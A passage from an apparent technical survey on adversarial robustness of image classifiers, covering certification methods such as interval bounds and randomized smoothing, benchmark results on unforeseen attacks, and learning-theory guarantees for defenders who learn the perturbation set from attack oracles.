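The calculation then proceeds layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the incoming ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outgoing ranges have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. For weights 3 and 4 and incoming half-widths of 1, the outgoing half-width is 7, as in the linear example. Between linear layers, most networks apply a simple function to each number, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. This function never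 reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

The last layer gives a range of scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation in the set can change the predicted label.

The ranges are often too wide because the method does not track how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose a layer copies a value between 1 and 3 into two places, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. A successful proof is still always correct, but the proof may fail for a picture whose classification no attack could change.

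Gowal and colleagues showed that training can reduce this problem. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst scores that the ranges allow, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. Training starts with ε = 0 and raises it slowly. Finding the ranges takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, they could prove resistance for 32.04% of test pictures, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier single model. They used an exact solver for this count and treated a picture as vulnerable if the solver ran out of time. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the figure was about 6%, even with a limit of only 1/255.

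### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses a different calculation, which works for a network of any size or design. Its best-known guarantee comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The defender runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on many copies of a picture, adding fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

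Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives the top answer for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

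The formula works because an adversary who changes the picture by δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the base classifier's mix of answers can't differ much between them. With two classes, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the top answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could lower it from 90% to 61%, but no further. The guarantee ends at a length of about 0.64, where the probability could reach 50%.

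A radius of 0.64 exceeds the usual l2 cap of 0.5, but it gives much weaker protection against l-infinity changes. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount produces a change with an l2 length about 55 times that amount, so the guarantee covers all l-infinity changes only up to 0.64/55, or about 3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. At the same noise level, the base classifier would then have to be wrong on no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000.

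Cohen and colleagues also prove that the l2 ball of radius R is exactly the set that can be certified from pA and pB. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed answer would flip. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that use other kinds of noise to certify sets of other shapes. The defender therefore has to know the adversary's set to choose the noise, even though training uses noisy pictures and no attack.

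In practice the defender has to estimate pA from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of pictures at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The larger radius needed four times as much noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

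### Current results on the standard benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack at fixed lp limits. Submitters know the perturbation set in advance, so the scores show what defenders can achieve with full knowledge. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models.

| Benchmark | Best robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy |
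|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 53.44% | 87.49% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.28% | 76.36% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 32.12% | 66.61% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 46.69% | 73.12% |

The best model on the first benchmark classifies 93.6% of the test pictures correctly without an attack, but AutoAttack still fools it on about 20% of those. Its accuracy under attack is much higher than the 2017 figure of 45.8%, which came from a weaker test. Progress may have slowed, though, since the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 analysis date from 2024.

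These models also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same design, or of a related design in about half of the comparisons, where no figure existed for the exact one. On clean pictures, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.59 points on the first benchmark and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

Larger perturbation sets are much harder to defend against, even when the defender knows them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

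### Should research assume a known set?

The main argument for assuming a precise perturbation set is that it lets others check claims about a defence. Mądry and colleagues wanted to replace defences against particular known attacks with a guarantee against every attack in a defined class. If a defender claims that a model withstands all changes to a picture up to 8/255, one change within that limit that fools the model refutes the claim for that picture. Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their models in this way. A claim about "imperceptible" changes is harder to refute, because the defender and the attacker can disagree about whether a change is visible. A proof such as Cohen and colleagues' also requires a defined set.

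Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reply that the set of allowed perturbations should come from a real threat. They call most of the games in defence papers "toy games" that relate to no specific security concern. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept obvious changes as long as they can follow the match. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, which can change pixels by far more than the 8/255 limit.

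Many attackers don't start from a given input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must make an undetectable change to a given input from those who may submit anything that looks genuine or does a certain job. A malware writer, for example, only needs a program that still works. Without an original x, there is no U(x) in which to measure distances, so the definition of full knowledge doesn't apply.

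Gilmer and colleagues aim this criticism at papers that claim to improve security. They accept other reasons for studying small perturbations. They also exempt, for example, a study of spam filters because it gives a realistic reason for limiting how many features the spammer can change.

Failing an lp benchmark is better evidence about a model's security than passing one. An attacker who is allowed to crop and re-film a video is also allowed to make tiny pixel changes, so a model that fails the benchmark would fail against this attacker too. Passing is weak evidence that the model would withstand cropping.

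Choosing an lp set for convenience can also do harm. Tramèr and Boneh cite cases in which training against one kind of perturbation made a model more vulnerable to another, so a defender who trains for a higher l-infinity score may weaken the model against the attack it actually faces.

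## How much robustness is lost when the attack differs from the one assumed?

A model trained against one attack can lose almost all of its robust accuracy under another. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network on l2 changes up to 0.5 and another on l-infinity changes up to 8/255, then tested both against the same twelve attacks.

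| Attack | What it does | Trained on l2 | Trained on l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| Glitch | greys the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bands | 80.30% | 75.94% |
| Wood | overlays rings like wood grain | 70.85% | 64.24% |
| l2 | changes colour values | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| Gabor | adds patterned noise | 66.93% | 68.94% |
| JPEG | changes the compressed form of the image | 64.22% | 54.02% |
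| Elastic | warps the image smoothly | 45.13% | 51.00% |
| ReColor | remaps colours | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons | 30.08% | 39.44% |
| l-infinity | changes colour values | 29.38% | 50.98% |
| Snow | adds snowflakes | 24.59% | 36.79% |
| Pixel | turns parts of the image into coarse blocks | 14.99% | 20.57% |
| StAdv | shifts pixels | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| Average of the twelve | | 44.25% | 48.66% |
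| Union of the twelve | | 0.10% | 1.31% |

The l2-trained network classifies 70.02% of images correctly under its own training attack and 0.79% under StAdv. It classifies only ten of the 10,000 test images correctly under all twelve attacks, a union accuracy of 0.1%. The l-infinity network does better under eight of the twelve. It averages 48.4% over the eleven attacks it was not trained on, compared with 41.9% for the l2 network, but its union accuracy is hardly better.

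Training on the wrong attack is still much better than no defence, at least on average. Eight of the twelve attacks (all but l2, l-infinity, StAdv and ReColor) come from a benchmark by Kang and colleagues. They report that an undefended CIFAR-10 model averages 7.4% under those eight. The l2 network averages 49.6% and the l-infinity network 51.4%, though neither was trained on any of the eight.

Results for unseen attacks also seem to vary more between trained models. Dai and colleagues report a second l2-trained network of the same design. Its accuracy under l2 attacks is within half a percentage point of the first network's, but its accuracy under ReColor is 44.94%, compared with 33.69% for the first.

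### Why some unseen attacks do little harm

Some unfamiliar attacks make changes close to the ones used in training. The JPEG attack, for example, alters the numbers that store an image in compressed form. The transform behind JPEG roughly preserves l2 length, so a small change to those numbers is also a small l2 change to the image. This is probably why the l2 network does ten points better under this attack than the l-infinity network.

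Similarly, the robustness lost between the two lp attacks depends on which one the network trained on. An l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 size more than three times the l2 network's training cap, and that network's accuracy falls to 29.38%. The l-infinity network scores 59.36% under the l2 attack, higher than under the attack it trained on.

StAdv makes much larger changes by either measure, and neither network was trained on anything like them. In the earlier example of a half-black, half-white picture, moving the boundary by a quarter of a pixel changes 96 colour values by 0.25 each. The l2 length of that change is about 2.4, nearly five times the l2 cap, and 0.25 is about eight times the l-infinity cap.

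Distance doesn't explain why Glitch is weak, since the attack greys the whole picture and so changes most of its colour values. It may be weak because the adversary controls only how the colour channels move within each band, which may leave the outline of a ship or a horse easy to recognise. But an attack that does little harm on one collection of images may do much more on another. In tests by Kang and colleagues on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Glitch cut an l2-trained network's accuracy from 56.1% to 12.2%.

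### ImageNet-UA

The first version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries"), was released in 2019 and had six test attacks: l1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Their limits have no common scale, so an amount of snow can't be equated with an amount of warping. Kang and colleagues therefore set each attack's limit using specialists, which are models trained on that attack. For CIFAR-10, they kept doubling the limit until a specialist's accuracy fell below 40%.

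Specialists also appear in the score for each attack:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the chosen strengths) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies at the same strengths).

A model with a UAR of 50 against an attack is about half as accurate as models trained against that attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training on l2 attacks raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. Training on l-infinity attacks helped up to a point, but when Kang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training to 8/255 and beyond, mUAR fell even as the model's score under l-infinity attacks kept rising. Testing only with l-infinity attacks would have made the stronger training look better. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image without using attacks, raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy.

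Maximilian Kaufmann led a 2023 revision with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters the image x according to a list of settings δ. In the Snow attack, the settings are the intensities of individual snowflakes. The adversary runs PGD on the settings instead of the pixels, and an lp limit on δ controls the attack's strength. Optimising the settings reduced the average accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 55.2% to 1.6%.

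The new score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium strength. To check that this strength left images recognisable, Kang and colleagues asked people to label them. They correctly labelled 91.2% of attacked images and 95.4% of clean ones. The exception was the Glitch attack, where they labelled 80.2% of images correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous.

| ImageNet model | Clean | l-infinity 4/255, PGD | UA2 |
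|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l-infinity | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on l-infinity | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2, ViT and DINOv2 are newer networks, and DINOv2 learned from a very large set of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-V2 has no resistance to l-infinity attacks, yet its UA2 is higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kang and colleagues conclude that ordinary progress in computer vision has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks, but not to lp attacks.

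They also recommend l2 training over l-infinity training as a baseline, because it averages 13.9% in the table and l-infinity training averages 10.0%. That gap comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the l2-trained ResNet-50 scores 39.7% and the l-infinity one 6.9%. Across the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. Among the CIFAR-10 networks from 2025, l-infinity training also has a slight lead across the same eight attacks, so the case for l2 training is weaker than it looks.

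All these scores assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the model. A small ConvNeXt-V2 averaged 12.15% under the eight attacks when the attacker had this access, and 67.66% when the attacker computed the changes on a ResNet-50 instead.

### MultiRobustBench

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues tested sixteen CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at twenty strengths each. The types are l1, l2, l-infinity, StAdv, ReColor, Elastic, two JPEG attacks and a perceptual attack. No model had trained on all nine types, so every defender had partial knowledge or none.

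The attack strengths are well above the usual limits, reaching 2.5 for l2 and 0.1 (about 25/255) for l-infinity. To make the results comparable, Dai and colleagues compute a competitiveness ratio. They divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a small network trained on the same attack at the same strength, and multiply by 100. A model that scores 30% where the specialist scores 60% has a ratio of 50. This ratio corrects for the difficulty of each strength separately, whereas UAR adds up the accuracies for one type of attack before dividing.

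One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio and the other by their lowest ratio. The top score on the first is 67.76, from a model trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks with extra data. The top score on the second is 3.30, from a different model trained on a perceptual attack. Every model in the study therefore has an accuracy of 3.3% or less under at least one attack.

A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would beat all sixteen models on the second leaderboard. Since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time under any attack, and its lowest ratio would be at least 10. All sixteen models therefore fail badly under at least one attack, and the differences between them are small. The attacks' strength may contribute to these failures as much as their novelty, because a model trained on l2 changes up to 0.5 is unlikely to withstand changes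 of 2.5.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to defend against. No model averaged more than 38.48 across strengths of the Elastic attack or 50.35 across strengths of StAdv, even though these ratios are already adjusted for how well a specialist does.

Dai and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes on a perceptual attack. The smaller ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. In the ImageNet-UA tests, by contrast, UA2 rose from 9.8% to 19.1% as ConvNeXt-V2 grew from about 29 million to 198 million parameters. Those networks were not adversarially trained, so they had no training attack to overfit to, which could explain the difference.

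*MultiRobustBench* also reports the stability score described earlier, which measures how gradually accuracy changes with attack strength. Among the leading models, it ranges from 1.75 (very gradual) to 5,823. The model that scored 1.75 was trained on no attacks, so its score compares its clean accuracy only with its accuracy under the mildest attacks. Very high scores can arise when two attacks have almost the same strength, because the calculation divides by the difference between their strengths. Neither extreme is much use for predicting how well a model would perform against a new attack.

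### Why a finite list is a poor substitute for the real adversary

An adversary who can make any change that people would overlook has endless options, but a benchmark can test only a short list of attacks. Adding an attack to the list can lower union accuracy but not raise it. Measured union accuracy is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the full range of attacks, provided that the adversary could use every attack on the list.

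An average over attacks depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. The l2-trained CIFAR-10 network averages 44.25% over the twelve attacks, but would average 48.2% without StAdv and 41.0% without Glitch.

The two measures can also favour different defences. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor attacks together, using the AVG and MAX objectives of Tramèr and Boneh.

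| Training objective | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 54.50% | 30.39% |
| MAX | 54.18% | 37.44% |

AVG is very slightly ahead on average accuracy but seven points behind on union accuracy. Dai and colleagues point out in *MultiRobustBench* that if the list includes one attack that no model can resist, every defence gets a low union accuracy, however well it handles the rest. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy corrects for this, but the evaluator then has to train a specialist for every attack and strength, and the scores depend on how good those specialists are.

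The choice of strength can change the ranking too. Kang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on l-infinity attacks with DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes, using PGD at three limits:

| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on l-infinity | 64.5% | 45.7% | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 42.3% | 39.7% | 37.7% |

ResNet-50 leads at 4/255, but DINOv2 is far ahead at 8/255. DINOv2's accuracy barely falls as the limit quadruples, which suggests that PGD was failing to find damaging changes. When Kang and colleagues switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2 fell to 0.0% at all three limits, while ResNet-50 lost at most about two points. DINOv2 also has the highest UA2 on ImageNet, but the eight attacks used to compute that score also rely on PGD, so weak search could partly explain its lead there.

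Once a test attack is public, designers can train a defence on it or adjust the defence until it withstands the attack. ImageNet-UA's rules forbid training on the test attacks, and Kang and colleagues set aside eleven of the nineteen attacks for adjusting defences. But some of those eleven resemble the core attacks used for testing. Whirlpool and Klotski move parts of the image, as Elastic does, so a designer who uses them may learn something about the test.

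Attack designers can make the same mistake. *RobustBench* (2020) notes that researchers had repeatedly tested new l-infinity attacks on the same public models by Mądry and colleagues, two for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10. Some of those attacks may have become specialised to these models, in which case they could make other models look safer than they are.

By 2025, researchers were also using the core attacks of ImageNet-UA for training. Dai and colleagues trained models on one attack and then updated them for another, using 144 pairs drawn from their twelve attacks. This was a reasonable way to study updates, but measuring robustness to unforeseen attacks in a model trained on Snow or Kaleidoscope requires different attacks.

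## What can be guaranteed when the perturbation set is unknown?

A benchmark tests a model only against the attacks on its list, so a defender who wants assurance about every change in an unknown perturbation set needs a proof. Proofs in learning theory typically show that a training procedure, given enough examples, will probably produce a model with low robust risk R(h), the share of examples the model gets wrong under at least one permitted change. Montasser and colleagues proved such results for a defender who can learn about the perturbation set only from attacks.

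### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

These proofs start from a hypothesis class H, which is a set of models, such as one network under every setting of its parameters. The results below mostly cover problems with two labels, + and −. A small example is the class of thresholds over the points 1 to 16. Threshold t labels every point up to t as + and every point above t as −, and t ranges from 1 to 16, so the class contains sixteen models.

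A more flexible class needs more training examples. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. Point 5 can get either label, because threshold 4 labels it − and threshold 5 labels it +. But no threshold labels a point − and a larger point +, so no two points can be labeled in every possible way. The VC dimension would still be 1 with a million points. Without an adversary, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random examples.

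The Littlestone dimension of H is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner in the following game. The opponent presents points one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the opponent then announces the right one. The opponent may announce any label, as long as at least one model in H agrees with all the announcements so far.

For the sixteen thresholds it is 4. The opponent starts with point 9, which thresholds 9 to 16 label + and thresholds 1 to 8 label −, and announces the opposite of the learner's guess. This leaves eight thresholds, which the opponent can cut to four, then two, then one in the same way, forcing a mistake each time. The learner can limit the total to four mistakes by always guessing the label that most of the remaining thresholds give, since each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

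Doubling the number of points lets the opponent force one more mistake. If a threshold can sit at any real number, the opponent can keep splitting the remaining interval forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though the VC dimension is still 1.

### Learning from attacks

Montasser and colleagues consider three ways a defender might learn about the perturbation set. The most powerful is the perfect attack oracle described earlier, which never misses a change that would fool the model. A defender with a perfect oracle for each of several perturbation sets also has one for their union, because the defender can query each in turn. The second is an imperfect oracle, which sometimes misses a successful attack. In the third, a live attacker targets the deployed model, and the defender sees the altered input and its true label after each successful attack.

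For the perfect oracle, the paper's simplest algorithm is CycleRobust. It assumes the realizable case, in which some model in H has zero robust risk. It uses an online learner, a procedure for playing the Littlestone game well.

1. Start with the online learner's initial model.
2. Ask the oracle whether this model withstands every permitted change to the first training example.
3. If the oracle returns an altered input that fools the model, give the online learner that input with the original label, and continue with the updated model.
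4. Do the same for the next example, and go back to the beginning after the last one.
5. Stop after a full pass in which the oracle finds nothing.

Suppose the training data consist of input 1, labelled +, and input 16, labelled −. The adversary can move input 1 to any point up to 12, and input 16 to any point down to 13. The defender doesn't know these limits. Fifteen of the sixteen thresholds classify the unaltered data perfectly, but only threshold 12 also classifies the data correctly after any change the adversary can make.

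In the run below, the online learner labels each point by a vote of the remaining thresholds and breaks ties in favour of +. The oracle returns the fooling point nearest to the original input.

| Query | Threshold tested | Input | Oracle's answer | Thresholds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 (+) | move it to 10 | 10 to 16 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 (−) | move it to 13 | 10 to 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 (+) | move it to 12 | 12 |
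| 4 | 12 | 16 (−) | no attack works | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 (+) | no attack works | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 (−) | no attack works | 12 |

Query 1 shows that the adversary can turn a + input into point 10, so a robust model must label 10 as +. That rules out thresholds 1 to 9. CycleRobust finds the right threshold after three successful attacks and needs three more queries to confirm it.

The worst case for this learner is an adversary who can move input 16 down to 2 but can't move input 1. The oracle then finds successful attacks on thresholds 9, 5, 3 and 2 in turn, and CycleRobust stops after ten queries. Every pass except the last contains at least one successful attack, and the number of successful attacks can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. So with m training examples and a Littlestone dimension of k, CycleRobust makes at most m(k + 1) queries. Montasser and colleagues give the figure as mk,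 which omits the final pass, which has no successful attacks, but this doesn't affect how the bound grows.

### Why the result holds for new examples

The final model depends only on the training examples where an attack succeeded, and there are at most k of those. Deleting any of the others would leave the model unchanged, so they work much like a test set that the model has passed. Montasser and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

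R(h) ≤ 2 / (m − 2k) × (k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

For the sixteen thresholds, k is 4. With 179 random training examples and at most 895 queries, the defender can be 95% sure that the robust risk is at most 10%. In general, the number of examples grows in proportion to (k + log(1/δ)) / ε, where ε is the robust risk the defender will accept.

This guarantee is probably vacuous for a neural network. By the voting argument, the Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. A two-label network with ten million 32-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power of 320 million settings, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 320 million, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The true dimension may be much smaller, but a useful guarantee would require a proof of that. It would also require a perfect oracle and parameters with zero robust risk, which no model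 on RobustBench comes close to achieving.

### Fewer examples, many more queries

A defender who knows the perturbation set can learn from far fewer examples. In 2019 the same three researchers proved that any class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable when the set is known, even if its Littlestone dimension is infinite. Their 2021 paper shows that a defender with only an oracle can learn from a similar number of examples if the Littlestone dimension is finite, though this takes an enormous number of queries.

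The algorithm, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), runs CycleRobust on every training subset of a certain small size and keeps all the resulting models. It then queries the oracle with artificial models, each built to fail on any altered input that a new combination of the kept models gets wrong, so the oracle must return an example for every such combination. Finally, RLUA combines kept models into a majority vote by boosting, which repeatedly adds a model that does well on the altered inputs the earlier ones got wrong.

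The number of examples grows roughly as d·d\*²/ε, where d is the VC dimension and d\* is the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and models, so it is the largest number of models that points can split in every possible way. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, but for linear classifiers it equals d. The number of examples doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension.

The number of queries is the Littlestone dimension times a factor that grows exponentially in d²d\*². The number of subsets alone makes the method impractical, since 100 training examples contain over 75 million subsets of five. The oracle must also accept artificial models from outside H, which an attack program written for one kind of network might not do.

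For known perturbation sets, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves that the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the VC dimension, an exponential improvement on the 2019 bound. The algorithm combines models trained on random selections of the data, using a solver that looks for the member of H with the fewest robust errors on each selection. The paper also proves that a defender who uses this solver fewer than d\* times can fail however many examples there are.

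That solver requires a known perturbation set. In the realizable case, CycleRobust solves the same problem using attack queries instead, so bagging might also reduce RLUA's enormous query count. However, CycleRobust can return models outside H, and the proof may not cover such models.

### Queries that no defender can avoid

Montasser and colleagues also prove that some dependence on the Littlestone dimension is unavoidable. In the earlier example, suppose the defender knows that inputs 1 and 16 each make up half of all inputs. The adversary's dividing line could lie after any point from 1 to 15, and a misplaced threshold fails on one of the two inputs. The oracle reveals as little as possible by returning the nearest fooling point. On average, each answer then leaves at least a quarter of the remaining possible positions for the line.

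By this argument, the defender needs at least ½ log₂(n − 1) queries for n thresholds. For the sixteen thresholds, this is just under two, so the defender needs at least two queries. The required number of queries grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, which is about log₂ n for n thresholds, while the VC dimension stays at 1. More training data would not help, because the defender in this argument already knows the distribution perfectly.

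The paper's summary table gives this proportional bound without restriction, but the proof covers only thresholds. For an arbitrary class, the proven minimum grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension. By this bound, a class with a Littlestone dimension of 65,536 would need at least two queries, whereas CycleRobust might make 65,537 passes through the training data, and the true requirement could be anywhere in between.

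Even this weak bound is infinite when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for thresholds on the real line. Thresholds are learnable when the defender knows the perturbation set, but no finite number of oracle queries is enough to learn them when the defender knows nothing about the set.

### When no model is perfectly robust

The guarantees are much weaker if every model in H has a robust risk above zero. One algorithm starts by giving the models equal votes, then reduces the vote of each model that misclassifies an altered input. Its robust risk is at most twice that of the best model in H, plus ε. If the best model fails on 25% of examples, the algorithm is guaranteed only to fail on no more than about 50%. With two labels, a model that always predicts the more common one meets that bound without any training.

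Montasser and colleagues can remove the factor of two, but only by searching every subset of the training data for the largest one that some model classifies robustly. A training set of 100 examples has about 10³⁰ subsets.

### Attack programs that miss

Real attack programs such as PGD are imperfect oracles. For these, Montasser and colleagues bound a different quantity, the model's error under future attacks by the program P′ that the defender trained with:

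Pr[ h(P′(x, y, h)) ≠ y ].

The defender attacks one training example after another and updates the model after every successful attack. Training stops once a model has withstood (1/ε) ln(k/δ) attacks in a row. For the sixteen thresholds, with ε = 10% and 95% confidence, that means 44 attacks, and the defender needs at most 220 examples. With 95% confidence, P′ then fools the final model at most 10% of the time, because at most k + 1 models appear during training and a model that P′ fools more often than that is unlikely to withstand 44 attacks in a row.

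The guarantee covers new examples, but only when they are attacked by the same program. Suppose the adversary can move input 1 as far as 12, but the defender's attack program tries moves of at most five points. Training starts at threshold 9. The program moves input 1 no further than 6 and input 16 no further than 13, and the model still classifies both correctly. Training therefore leaves the threshold at 9, with zero error under P′, but the real adversary can move input 1 to 10 and succeed every time.

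P′ may choose different perturbations for different models, but its procedure for choosing them must stay fixed. For example, PGD with more steps counts as a different attacker.

This is why Dai and Mittal treat generalization from P′ to the true attack P as an open problem. Montasser and colleagues end with much the same question of when a model trained against one attacker will withstand another. A later bound by Dai and colleagues depends on how much a model's outputs vary within the target perturbation set.

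Standard adversarial training lacks even the narrower guarantee. Montasser and colleagues note that nobody had proved that it produces models that withstand PGD on new examples, and that deep networks often failed to in experiments. They describe their own methods as considerably more sophisticated and perhaps not easy to implement.

### A live attacker

A defender who can update a deployed model has a stronger guarantee in one respect. In the setting studied by Montasser and colleagues, an attacker sees the current model and alters inputs from a random stream. After each successful attack, the defender learns the altered input's true label and updates the model by giving the input and label to an online learner. If some model in H has zero robust risk, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension of H. An attacker could fool the sixteen-threshold system at most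 four times.

This bound holds even if the attacker is imperfect or changes methods, because the opponent in the Littlestone game can choose points in any way. For example, the attacker could start with small pixel changes and switch to shifting pixels, as long as one model in H withstands both.

The bound limits the number of successes but not when they happen. An attacker may fail for a year and then succeed the next day, so a year without a success is no evidence that the attacks are over. Four successes may be acceptable against a spam filter but not against a system that reads stop signs. The defender also has to notice each successful attack and find the right label, which could be difficult if the attacker has reason to hide the attack.

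Extra training data can't always reduce the number of successful attacks. For thresholds, Montasser and colleagues prove that this number must grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension even if the defender knows the distribution of unaltered inputs perfectly. They leave open whether more data would help for other hypothesis classes.

### When the defender has a list of candidates

A defender often knows something about the perturbation set. Lechner and colleagues assume that the true set belongs to a known class of candidates, and their results depend on whether those candidates can be ranked by size. A candidate U is no larger than a candidate V if, for every model in H and every input, V can change the model's answer whenever U can. The l2 balls of all radii can be ranked this way. A collection of l2 and l-infinity balls usually can't, because an l2 ball and an l-infinity ball may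 each contain perturbations that the other lacks.

For classes of finite VC dimension, the table gives their results and Montasser and colleagues' result for unrestricted sets. "No" means that at least one such class can't be learned.

| Candidates for the true set | Examples alone | With a perfect oracle | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ordered family, realizable | yes | yes | yes |
| one ordered family, not realizable | no | yes | not covered |
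| several ordered families, realizable | no | yes | yes |
| any set at all, realizable | no | if the Littlestone dimension is finite | if the disagreement coefficient is finite |

When the family is ordered and some model is perfectly robust, the defender can look for the largest candidate that some model in H withstands on every training example. The true set also passes this test, so it is no larger than that candidate. For example, suppose class A lies at 0 on a number line and class B at 1, and the adversary can move both by the same unknown distance. The largest distance that a threshold can withstand is just under 0.5, with the boundary in the middle, and that boundary is also safe for every smaller distance.

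Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so a defender who knows nothing about the perturbation set can't learn them, even with a perfect oracle. If the defender knows that the candidate perturbation sets are ordered, thresholds become learnable with no oracle queries. The general bound isn't practical because the number of examples grows as d·2^d, where d is the VC dimension, and this factor is about 21 million when d is 20.

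This method fails when no model is perfectly robust. Suppose 60% of inputs are at 0 with label A, 40% are at 1 with label B, and the adversary can move each input by up to either 0.1 or 1.2. If the limit is 0.1, a boundary at 0.5 makes no errors. If it is 1.2, the adversary can make that boundary misclassify every input, and the defender does better by always answering A, which is wrong 40% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so the defender can't use them to choose between the two classifiers.

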